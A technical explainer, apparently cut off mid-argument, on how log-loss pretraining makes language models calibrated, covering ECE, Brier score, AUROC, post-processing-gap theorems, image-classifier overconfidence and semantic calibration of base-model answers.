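# Calibration in language models: how log-loss training produces it and post-training degrades it

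## What calibration is and how to measure it in a language model

A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% probability should be right. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was generally well calibrated before the training that turned it into an assistant, and less so afterward. Calibration is different from accuracy. Two models may both be right 90% of the time, but if only one has low confidence in the answers it gets wrong, users of that model know which answers to check.

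### Tokens, base models and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. To write a response, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

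p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training begins with a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the model to lower its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so it is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that follows. The average of this loss over text is the cross-entropy. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues text, so researchers who want answers from it usually put a few solved examples before the question to make an answer the natural continuation.

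Everything done to the model afterwards is post-training, and four methods are relevant here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example responses; developers call it instruction tuning when the examples show a model following instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but trains the language model on them without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward when a program can confirm the answer, for example by checking the final number in a mathematics problem or running tests on a piece of code. Of the four, only SFT keeps the cross-entropy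 loss of pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) bases its predictions about which models are calibrated on this difference.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

The standard definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

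P(the answer is right | the confidence is p) = p.

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so no confidence other than 0 or 1 can match it exactly. Researchers also have to specify the collection, because a model may be calibrated on trivia questions and badly miscalibrated on mathematics. Most studies look only at the model's confidence in its top answer. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) sets out stricter definitions, which require the probabilities of all the possible answers to be correct.

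A reliability diagram shows how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To draw one, a researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and plots a point for each bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, because the model was right less often than its confidence implied, and points above it mean underconfidence. The plain diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a handful of questions.

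Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into a single number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of right answers in the bin and conf_b is the average confidence there. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and reports only three levels of confidence (the numbers are invented):

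| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.115. The model answers 72 of the 100 questions correctly, with an average confidence of 0.835. The difference between its average confidence and its accuracy is also 0.115 because every bin errs in the same direction. If some bins were overconfident and others underconfident, average confidence could match accuracy even with an ECE well above zero.

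### What ECE leaves out

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier that is shown ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7. Its calibration error is zero. In the invented example, a model that gave all 100 of its answers a confidence of 0.72 would also have an ECE of zero, but a user could not tell from its confidence which 28 answers were wrong.

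Such a model lacks discrimination, meaning that its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can be extremely overconfident and still score high.

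The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. Like log loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. ECE is not strictly proper, so a model that answers 72% of questions correctly can get a perfect ECE by reporting 0.72 every time, even when better information is available.

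The table below gives scores for four ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers. "Overconfident" is the model from the example above. "Flat" gives every answer 0.72. "Corrected" keeps the three groups but gives each answer its group's actual accuracy, which is 0.55, 0.70 or 0.80. "Certain" gives every answer 1.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.115 | 0.207 | 0.62 |
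| Flat | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.193 | 0.62 |
| Certain | 0.280 | 0.280 | 0.50 |

The flat model beats the overconfident one on ECE and, narrowly, on the Brier score, although its confidence carries no information about individual answers. Lane describes a decomposition that explains why. The Brier score equals a calibration term, minus a term for how widely accuracy varies between the groups, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the overconfident model, the sum is 0.0148 − 0.0091 + 0.2016. Its inflated confidence raises the score more than its sorting of the answers lowers it. Correcting the confidence values removes the first term, which brings the score below the flat model's. The correction doesn't affect AUROC because the order of the answers stays the same.

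The "certain" row matters most for comparing models. A model that is always certain has an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy. No model with the same accuracy that is overconfident in every bin can have a higher ECE, because such a model's ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and confidence cannot exceed 1. This maximum falls as accuracy rises. A model that is always certain and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.40, while a successor that is just as certain but right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10. The drop comes entirely from higher accuracy, so it is not evidence that the successor's confidence better reflects which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

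An ECE is hard to interpret without the accuracy next to it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, compared pairs of models on five benchmarks, either a small model and a large one or a model with and without reasoning. Across 40 such comparisons, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67. One of their remedies is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which makes the two accuracies equal. After controls of this kind, the model with the better raw ECE was often the worse calibrated of the two. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted the ceiling alongside their own measurements and, among overconfident models, saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what the ceiling accounts for.

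ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. The two methods can give different values for the same model. Tiny changes in confidence can also produce large changes in ECE. If a model gives 100 answers, all with confidence 0.5, and half are right, the ECE is zero. Suppose the confidence then changes to 0.501 for the right answers and 0.499 for the wrong ones. If a bin boundary lies at 0.5, the upper bin has an accuracy of 1, the lower bin has an accuracy of 0, and the ECE jumps to 0.499. With a single bin from 0.4 to 0.6, the ECE would stay at zero.

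*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) removes the bin boundaries. The method takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer and averages it over answers of similar confidence, giving gradually less weight to those further away. SmoothECE is the average size of these smoothed differences. An algorithm sets the width of the smoothing in proportion to the measured calibration error, so the user doesn't have to choose it. If SmoothECE is 0.05, moving the model's confidences by no more than 0.05 on average is enough to make them perfectly calibrated. For language models, though, the choice of estimator often matters less than the choice of what to count as the model's confidence.

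### Three ways of reading a model's confidence

An image classifier gives each label a probability, which is the obvious measure of its confidence. A language model produces text, so researchers have to decide where in the process to measure confidence. The examples below use the question "In which year did the Suez Canal open?", to which the right answer is 1869. The confidence values are invented, but the methods for measuring them are in common use.

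Measuring the option probability requires a multiple-choice version of the question. The researcher lists (A) 1859, (B) 1869, (C) 1879 and (D) 1889, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and looks up the probabilities the model gives the four labels as the next token. If B gets 0.74, that is the model's confidence in 1869. Kadavath and colleagues point out that without a visible list, probability spreads over different wordings of one answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so no single wording reflects the model's full confidence. They also apply the method to the model's own answers. After the model proposes an answer, the researcher shows it that answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability of the label for "True", which they call P(True), is the model's confidence in its answer.

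Semantic confidence needs no list of options. The researcher asks the question many times, drawing each response from the model's unaltered probabilities, and sorts the responses by meaning. "1869", "It opened in 1869" and "The canal opened in November 1869" count as the same answer. If 31 of 50 responses give 1869, the semantic confidence is 0.62. Nakkiran and colleagues use 50 responses per question, and a second language model sorts them when simple text matching is not enough. They grade only the most common answer, so the accuracy in this kind of test is that of a vote among the model's responses. The method takes more computation than asking once, since every question needs dozens of responses.

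To measure stated confidence, a researcher prompts the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, and the model writes, for example, "1869" and "0.95". This works even when a company gives no access to token probabilities, and it is the measure closest to what ordinary users see. But the model generates the text "0.95" because those characters are likely to come next, and that likelihood differs from the probability that 1869 is right.

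One model has given 0.74, 0.62 and 0.95 for the same fact. It takes many questions to determine which of these readings is calibrated. The option probability is calibrated at 0.74 if the model is right on 74% of the multiple-choice questions where it gives its answer that probability. The same model may write "0.95" after nearly every answer and be right on far fewer than 95% of them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated stated confidence, and that the reverse also happens. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which reading was tested.

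Naming the type of confidence reading may not be enough to specify a calibration result. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five instruction-tuned models on four sets of questions. They compared each answer's stated confidence with a score built from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. They kept the answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when computing the token score. That score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, along with a request for a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which of the two readings had the lower ECE.

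The token score also ranked the answers differently. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, above the stated confidence's 0.702, and rescaling alone could not have caused that rise. Changing the prompt moved the gap between the two readings by an average of 0.287, while replacing the standard ten-bin ECE with other estimators, including SmoothECE, moved it by only 0.005 to 0.027. Kim and Kang found that the prompt had a weaker effect in the base versions of the same five models.

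## Why minimising log loss produces calibrated probabilities

Log loss depends only on the probability a model gave to the token that followed, and has no term that compares confidence with accuracy. Minimising it still favours calibration because of how the average loss depends on the model's probabilities when more than one token could come next.

### The true probability has the lowest expected loss

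Suppose that token y follows a certain context with probability p(y), and that a model gives it probability q(y). The model's expected loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits this into two parts:

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log (p(y) / q(y)) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p), the entropy of the next token, depends only on the text, so no model can reduce it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using q when the true probabilities are p. Since log t is never greater than t − 1, −KL(p ‖ q) is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which is zero. The divergence is therefore never negative, and is zero only when q equals p. The true probabilities give the lowest expected loss, which makes log loss a proper scoring rule.

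In this two-outcome example, a particular token follows 70% of the time. The losses below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Probability reported | Expected loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 | 0.028 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the loss by 0.25 in the 70% of cases where the token follows, but raises it by 1.10 in the other 30%. The second effect is larger, so exaggeration doesn't pay on average. (A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not proper in this sense, which matters later for reinforcement learning.)

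### Calibration is only one part of the loss

A model meets many different contexts, and its average loss also depends on how well it tells them apart. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, separate these contributions. Let X be the context, Y the next token and q the model's prediction. Let c(q) be the actual distribution of next tokens over all the contexts in which the model makes the prediction q. Then

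average loss = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q) + E[KL(c(q) ‖ q)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with full knowledge of the context. The second is the information about the next token that the context contains but the prediction does not. The third is the calibration error, which is zero if c(q) equals q for every prediction q.

The invented set of 100 answers from the previous section shows the same split. Here the outcome is whether an answer is right. The middle column combines the first two terms into what statisticians call the refinement error.

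| Model | Refinement error | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.571 | 0.079 | 0.650 |
| Flat | 0.593 | 0 | 0.593 |
| Corrected | 0.571 | 0 | 0.571 |
| Certain | 0.593 | infinite | infinite |

The model that always reports certainty has an infinite log loss because it gives zero probability to outcomes that occur. The other three models rank in the same order as on the Brier score. A model can have a lower log loss because it is better calibrated, as the corrected model is compared with the overconfident one, or because its predictions are more informative, as the corrected model's are compared with the flat one's. A researcher cannot determine the reason from the total alone.

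The decomposition also implies a check on calibration, since a fully calibrated model's average log loss equals the average entropy of its predictions. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) applies a version of this check to long generated texts, comparing the entropy of what a model generates with its log loss on human text. The two diverge because entropy per step rises as the generated text gets longer. In models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, this error accumulated at about the same rate in larger models as in smaller ones. A model that is calibrated on the next token of human text can still be miscalibrated over long stretches of its own output.

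### Why the global minimum does not explain calibration

The derivation so far applies to a model that gives the true probability in every context, which no language model does. If one did, the second term of the decomposition would be zero, and a larger model could not have a lower loss. An explanation of calibration in real models has to work for models whose probabilities are still far from the true ones.

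A model can have the lowest log loss its form allows and still be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve by minimising log loss. Half of the data points belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A smooth curve can't reproduce those two jumps. The best one gives a probability of about 0.79 at 0.9, where the true value is 0.5, and about 0.83 at 1.1, where the true value is 1.

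Logistic regression could have produced a calibrated predictor here, a flat curve at 0.5, but that curve has a higher loss than the miscalibrated one because it uses none of the information in the data. Minimising a proper loss, even perfectly, can therefore favour a miscalibrated model over a calibrated one when the set of available models is too restricted.

### Calibration and the post-processing gap

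Logistic regression cannot correct its own output. Replacing 0.79 with 0.5 and 0.83 with 1 on the fitted curve would lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues turned this observation into a general result about post-processing, meaning any function that maps the model's probability to another one without using the input again.

In the simplest version of the argument, post-processing can apply any function to the model's reported probabilities. A model is then perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing can lower its expected loss. If the model is calibrated, the outcome occurs with frequency v among the cases where it reports v, so v is the best report because the loss is proper. If it is not calibrated, replacing v with the actual frequency in those cases lowers the loss. Neither half of the argument requires the model to be close to the truth.

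Real models are at best nearly calibrated, and a neural network can't easily represent a correction that jumps about arbitrarily. The main theorem therefore uses smooth corrections and compares two quantities. Let f be the model's probability and y the outcome, 1 or 0. For the squared loss (y − f)², the post-processing gap, pGap, is the largest reduction in average loss from replacing f with f + η(f). The adjustment η must be a function with slope between −1 and 1, so similar probabilities receive similar adjustments. The smooth calibration error, smCE, is the largest value of

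E[(y − f) × η(f)]

over functions η with the same limit on slope and values between −1 and 1. The function η assigns a weight to each level of confidence, and the maximum picks the weights that best expose a pattern of errors. If a model is overconfident by 0.1 at every level, its smCE is 0.1. The theorem is

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 × smCE.

The lower bound has a short proof. For any η, let β be the value of the expectation. Expanding the square shows that shifting every prediction by β × η(f) changes the average loss by −2β² plus at most β², so the loss falls by at least β². A smooth correction can therefore always reduce the loss of a model with a large calibration error. Conversely, the upper bound shows that no smooth correction can reduce the loss of a nearly calibrated model by much.

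For log loss, the corrections apply to the logit, log(f / (1 − f)), which a network computes just before its final probability. Adjustments may be at most 4 in either direction, again with slope between −1 and 1. Smooth calibration error needs a matching definition, with weights that vary with the logit and have slope at most 1/4. This version is never smaller than the ordinary smCE. The result is

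2 × smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 4 × smCE.

The change to logits is necessary. Suppose two equally common cases have true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and a model outputs probabilities extremely close to 0 and 1 respectively. Its ordinary smCE is only about 0.05, but its log loss can be arbitrarily large, and so can the reduction in log loss from correcting the probabilities directly.

A model has local loss optimality if no simple adjustment of this kind would noticeably lower its loss on new data. "Local" refers to these adjustments, unlike in "local minimum", which means that no small change to the network's parameters would lower the loss.

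### A model that gives 70% and is right 60% of the time

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.7 on a large group of questions and is right on 60% of them. Its average log loss on the group is

−0.6 × log 0.7 − 0.4 × log 0.3 = 0.696.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to answers that are right 60% of the time. Giving 0.6 instead would reduce its expected loss by about 0.023 nats per question, to 0.673. This correction lowers the logit from 0.85 to 0.41, well within the allowed range. By the theorem, an smCE of 0.1 means the saving must be between 0.02 and 0.4 nats, so 0.023 is close to the lower bound. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same two percentages to argue that a base model should already have learned such an easy correction.

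The possible reduction in log loss shrinks roughly with the square of the calibration error. A model that gives 0.70 and is right 69% of the time could reduce its loss by only 0.00024 nats, about a hundredth as much. Training on log loss therefore clearly pushes a model towards removing large calibration errors, but only very weakly towards removing small ones.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues looked for savings of this kind in 45 publicly released models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. They left each model unchanged and fitted corrections that received only its predicted probabilities, then scored them on different texts. The corrections, which ranged from one or two adjustable numbers to a small neural network, saved less than 0.34% of the original log loss.

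This is direct evidence that the models are near local loss optimality, but it doesn't prove that their calibration error is tiny. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note, a better correction may exist even when the one tested saves little. The theorem also relates the loss gap to the square of the calibration error, so a small gap can permit a much larger error. If a model's loss were 2.5 nats per token, a 0.34% saving would be 0.0085 nats. Even if no better correction existed, a gap of that size would permit a smooth calibration error of up to 0.065.

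### What researchers have proved about training

The theorem links calibration to a property of the finished model. It doesn't show that training produces that property, and the proofs that address this cover only idealised forms of training.

Błasiok and colleagues prove one such result for training that minimises the squared loss plus a penalty of λ times the model's complexity. They assume that the available models include every post-processed version of each model, and that post-processing adds at most 1 to the complexity. If a correction could lower the loss by more than λ, it would lower the penalised loss too, so the minimiser would already include it. The minimiser's smCE is therefore at most √λ. This explains why depth may matter in neural networks, since a few extra layers can compute a correction and logistic regression has no such layers.

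Earlier the same year, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had proved a related result that needs no explicit penalty, in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. They consider networks with n nodes whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible at that size. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every such network is calibrated to within √(α + ε) according to any test that a network of k nodes can carry out. The tests can use the input as well as the prediction, so they include calibration within groups of inputs, which is called multicalibration.

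If a k-node network can detect an error in a second network, adding k + 2 nodes to the second network can correct the error and lower the loss. The lowest achievable loss never rises with size and always lies between 0 and 1, so an extra k + 2 nodes can reduce it by more than α at only a limited number of sizes. At all other sizes, a nearly optimal network cannot have a large detectable error. With k = 1,000 and α = 0.0001, which allows an error of about 0.01, there could be about 10 million exceptions, so the guarantee is useful only if the network size n can range over far more values than that.

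Both results assume that training minimises the expected loss on the whole distribution, while real training uses a finite sample. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, address this for training with a common penalty on the squared size of the fitted function. With n examples and probability at least 1 − δ, they show that

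smCE ≤ √(λ + err) + 6R + √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, err is how far training fell short of the minimum, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the available functions can fit random labels. The bound again requires that post-processed models remain among the available functions. Fujisawa and Futami checked this condition for kernel methods, which predict from similarity to the training examples. It holds for one type of kernel with a single input variable, but fails for the same kernel with several inputs and for the widely used Gaussian kernel. They could still bound the error in those cases, but at a slower rate. None of these results cover transformers trained on text.

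*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler argument for language models. The argument multiplies the probability of every response above some threshold probability by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the derivative of the log loss with respect to s equals the total probability the model gives to those responses minus their share of the training distribution. If the two differ, a small change in s lowers the loss, so a model able to make that change is not at a local minimum. This establishes agreement at only one threshold, which is a weaker condition than a low ECE.

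A calibrated model can still make false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that calibration can make them unavoidable for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to give wrong dates for at least 20% of birthday questions.

The remaining step is to assume that training ends near local loss optimality. Researchers train language models with variants of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of text, and nobody has proved that this procedure gets that close on natural text. Błasiok and colleagues call their account of practical networks heuristic. The assumption is much weaker than global optimality, though, since it requires only that no easy improvements remain after training.

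### Image classifiers trained with the same loss

Image classifiers are a hard case for this account because many of those in use around 2017 were badly overconfident, even though developers usually train them on log loss too. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.165 for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Dividing the network's logits by a single constant, chosen on held-out images, reduced the ECE to 0.013. The network was clearly far from local loss optimality on new images, since such a simple correction was available.

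Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence towards 1. That confidence is well calibrated on the training set, where the network is almost always right, but too high on other images. Guo and colleagues found that after a certain point in training, the log loss on held-out images rose even as the error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. Developers who chose the network with the fewest errors would therefore have chosen one with worse probabilities.

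Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested this explanation by varying how often a network saw the same data. They trained networks to tell cars from trucks, using either 10,000 images repeated 100 times or new images throughout. With repetition, a network's ECE on test images was below 0.05 early in training, even though it misclassified more than 20% of them. Later, its training ECE fell to zero while its test ECE rose almost to its test error rate, which is the ECE of a model that is always certain. With new images throughout, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05. Across several architectures, the difference between test and training ECE was no larger than the difference between test and training error. Carrell and colleagues describe this as a pattern in their experiments that may have exceptions.

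These findings are consistent with how large language models are usually trained. If a model sees each passage only once, every new batch is unseen text, so lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the loss on new data. By the same reasoning, a language model trained repeatedly on a small corpus could become as overconfident as the older image classifiers.

When data must be repeated, stopping training before the held-out loss rises gives calibration some protection. But this may not stop training at the point of best calibration, because held-out loss also includes refinement error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes the usual stopping point as a compromise, because calibration may already be getting worse while the predictions are still becoming more informative. It proposes training until refinement error is lowest, then correcting the calibration.

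The amount of training data doesn't fully explain how well a model is calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated. Increasing the pretraining data for one older design from 1.3 million to 300 million images made it more accurate but had no consistent effect on its calibration. After a correction for average overconfidence, one such network had an ECE of 0.0185 with both the smallest and the largest dataset. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture explains much of the difference between families.

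Their result limits the explanation based on repeated data but does not refute it, because all the networks finished training on the same 1.3 million images. It does mean that knowing a network was trained with log loss on plentiful data is not enough to predict how well calibrated it will be.

### Calibrated with respect to which text?

The expected losses above are averages over a distribution, which for a base model is its training text. The true probability p in the derivation is therefore how often a token follows the preceding context in such text, not the probability that the resulting statement is true. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states that matching the training data leads to calibrated confidence on a task if the data represent that task.

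A model can be calibrated about its training text but not about the truth, as common misconceptions show. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the passages that state how much of their brain people use give the figure as 10%, which is false. A base model that minimises log loss will give "10" a probability of about 0.8 in that context. This is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of the text, but on a test of such questions the model would be confident and nearly always wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that base models reproduce errors from their training text, and that post-training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions.

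Calibration over all the training text also doesn't guarantee calibration on each part of it. Overconfidence in mathematics could offset underconfidence in history. A model that can tell the subjects apart could lower its log loss by correcting these errors, but the reduction depends on how common each subject is. The error in the earlier example adds 0.023 nats per item within its group. If the group makes up one ten-thousandth of the training text, correcting the error lowers the average loss by only 0.0000023 nats. The multicalibration theorem is also weaker for rare groups, because its bound on the error within a group is the overall bound divided by the group's share of the data. An overall bound of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 0.1 for a group that makes up a tenth of the data, but it guarantees nothing for a group that makes up a hundredth, because the bound there is 1.

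The theory of log loss does not guarantee calibration on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Minderer and colleagues tested image models on photographs with added blur, noise and other distortions, and calibration error generally grew as the distortions became more severe. It grew more slowly in the newer model families, so good calibration can carry over to unfamiliar inputs to some extent.

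Researchers usually test a base model on one benchmark at a time, such as a set of trivia questions. To predict calibration on each benchmark, Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume local loss optimality on that benchmark separately. They consider this plausible when the benchmark resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. They also make this assumption when they extend the argument from single tokens to whole answers.

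## From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers in base models

The theory in the previous section concerns the next token, so questions with single-token answers test it most directly. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on such questions. They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, along with MMLU (57 subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), LogiQA (logic) and QuALITY (reading long passages). On all of these tests, when the prompt listed the options with letters, the probability the largest model gave an option came close to how often options given that probability were correct.

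### How the question is laid out

BIG-bench's default format lists the options without letters, so a model has to write out its choice in full. Calibration was worse in that format than with lettered options. Putting five solved examples before the question improved calibration, although it was usually good without them. Larger models were better calibrated in almost every case. Across the BIG-bench tasks, though, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relation between accuracy and calibration error.

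Solved examples in the prompt don't always improve calibration. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) describes a trade-off between accuracy and calibration when models such as LLaMA-7B learn a task from such examples. Using eight examples or a larger model reduced the trade-off.

The good result on TruthfulQA is surprising, since a base model that reproduces common misconceptions should be confidently wrong. Including lettered options in the prompt may change what the model predicts, because they make the prompt look like an exam, and in text about exams the answer that follows is usually right.

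Kadavath and colleagues also replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", which is the right answer whenever the option it replaced was right. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, even when given twenty solved examples. Using this option properly requires a model to judge whether each of the other options is right, whereas it can be calibrated on an ordinary list just by weighing the options against each other.

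P(True), the probability that a model gives to the label "True" when shown a proposed answer, tests that judgement directly. Kadavath and colleagues first tested it on the right answer and a random wrong answer to each BIG-bench question. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The model's own answers were harder to judge. Without solved examples, P(True) for these answers was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, but with twenty it became reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

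Base models are much worse calibrated when they have to write their confidence as a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six recent base models on MMLU and measured an ECE of 0.02 to 0.19 for P(True) and 0.17 to 0.52 for stated percentages.

### One answer, many wordings

Most questions don't come with a list of options, so different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues describe this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). Suppose a model gives "1869" a probability of 0.30, "It opened in 1869" 0.20, and longer sentences with the same date 0.12 in total. Each figure may accurately predict how people phrase the answer. The model's confidence in 1869 is the sum, 0.62, but no single response has that probability.

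Adding up the probabilities of an answer's wordings doesn't guarantee calibration either, because errors that cancel out over single tokens can remain in whole answers. Suppose half the answers in some text are "North Korea" and half are "South Africa". A model gives "North" and "South" a probability of 0.5 each, then "Korea" and "Africa" 0.5 each, whatever the first word was. Each of its token predictions comes true half the time, so they are perfectly calibrated. But it gives "North Korea" a probability of 0.25, when the true frequency is 0.5, and also gives 0.25 to "North Africa", which never occurs.

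A further problem with long responses is that the model continues its own text, including any mistakes, whereas in training it always continued human text. Cao and colleagues cite a bound on the resulting gap between entropy and log loss. If the model's average divergence from the true distribution is ε per token, the gap at step t can be as large as ε + √(εt), which grows with the length of the text.

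Counting how often sampled answers agree avoids the problem of competing wordings. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared this method with using the probability of the response itself, testing both on Google's base model PaLM. They sampled ten responses per question and measured the share that matched the model's most likely answer.

| Questions | Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
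|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Probability of the response | 0.205 | 0.826 |
| TriviaQA | Agreement among samples | 0.052 | 0.844 |
| Natural Questions (unambiguous) | Probability of the response | 0.141 | 0.843 |
| Natural Questions (unambiguous) | Agreement among samples | 0.103 | 0.830 |

Agreement had the lower calibration error on both sets, but the two measures separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The advantage of agreement was therefore mostly that its level of confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. Cole and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even likelier, so their agreement shares are higher than the model's unaltered probabilities would give. Their test doesn't show whether those probabilities are calibrated over meanings, or why pretraining on tokens would make them so.

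### Calibration over groups of responses

Nakkiran and colleagues address both questions, starting with a function B that assigns every possible response to a group. If B groups responses by meaning, semantic confidence is the total probability of the most likely group. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often that group contains the right answer. The mathematics works for any grouping, and multiple-choice questions are the special case in which each label is its own group.

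Their first theorem extends the link between calibration and local loss optimality from single predictions to groups. It uses a particular family of adjustments. For each level of semantic confidence c, choose a factor s, multiply the probability of every response in the largest group by s, and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to 1. If the largest group is right in a share a of these cases, the average log loss per response changes by

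log(1 − c + cs) − a log s.

At s = 1, which changes nothing, the slope of this expression is c − a. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a slightly smaller s lowers the loss, and if accuracy exceeds confidence, a slightly larger s does. If the two are equal, no value of s lowers the loss, because the expression is convex in log s. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated over the groups exactly when no adjustment in this family can lower its loss.

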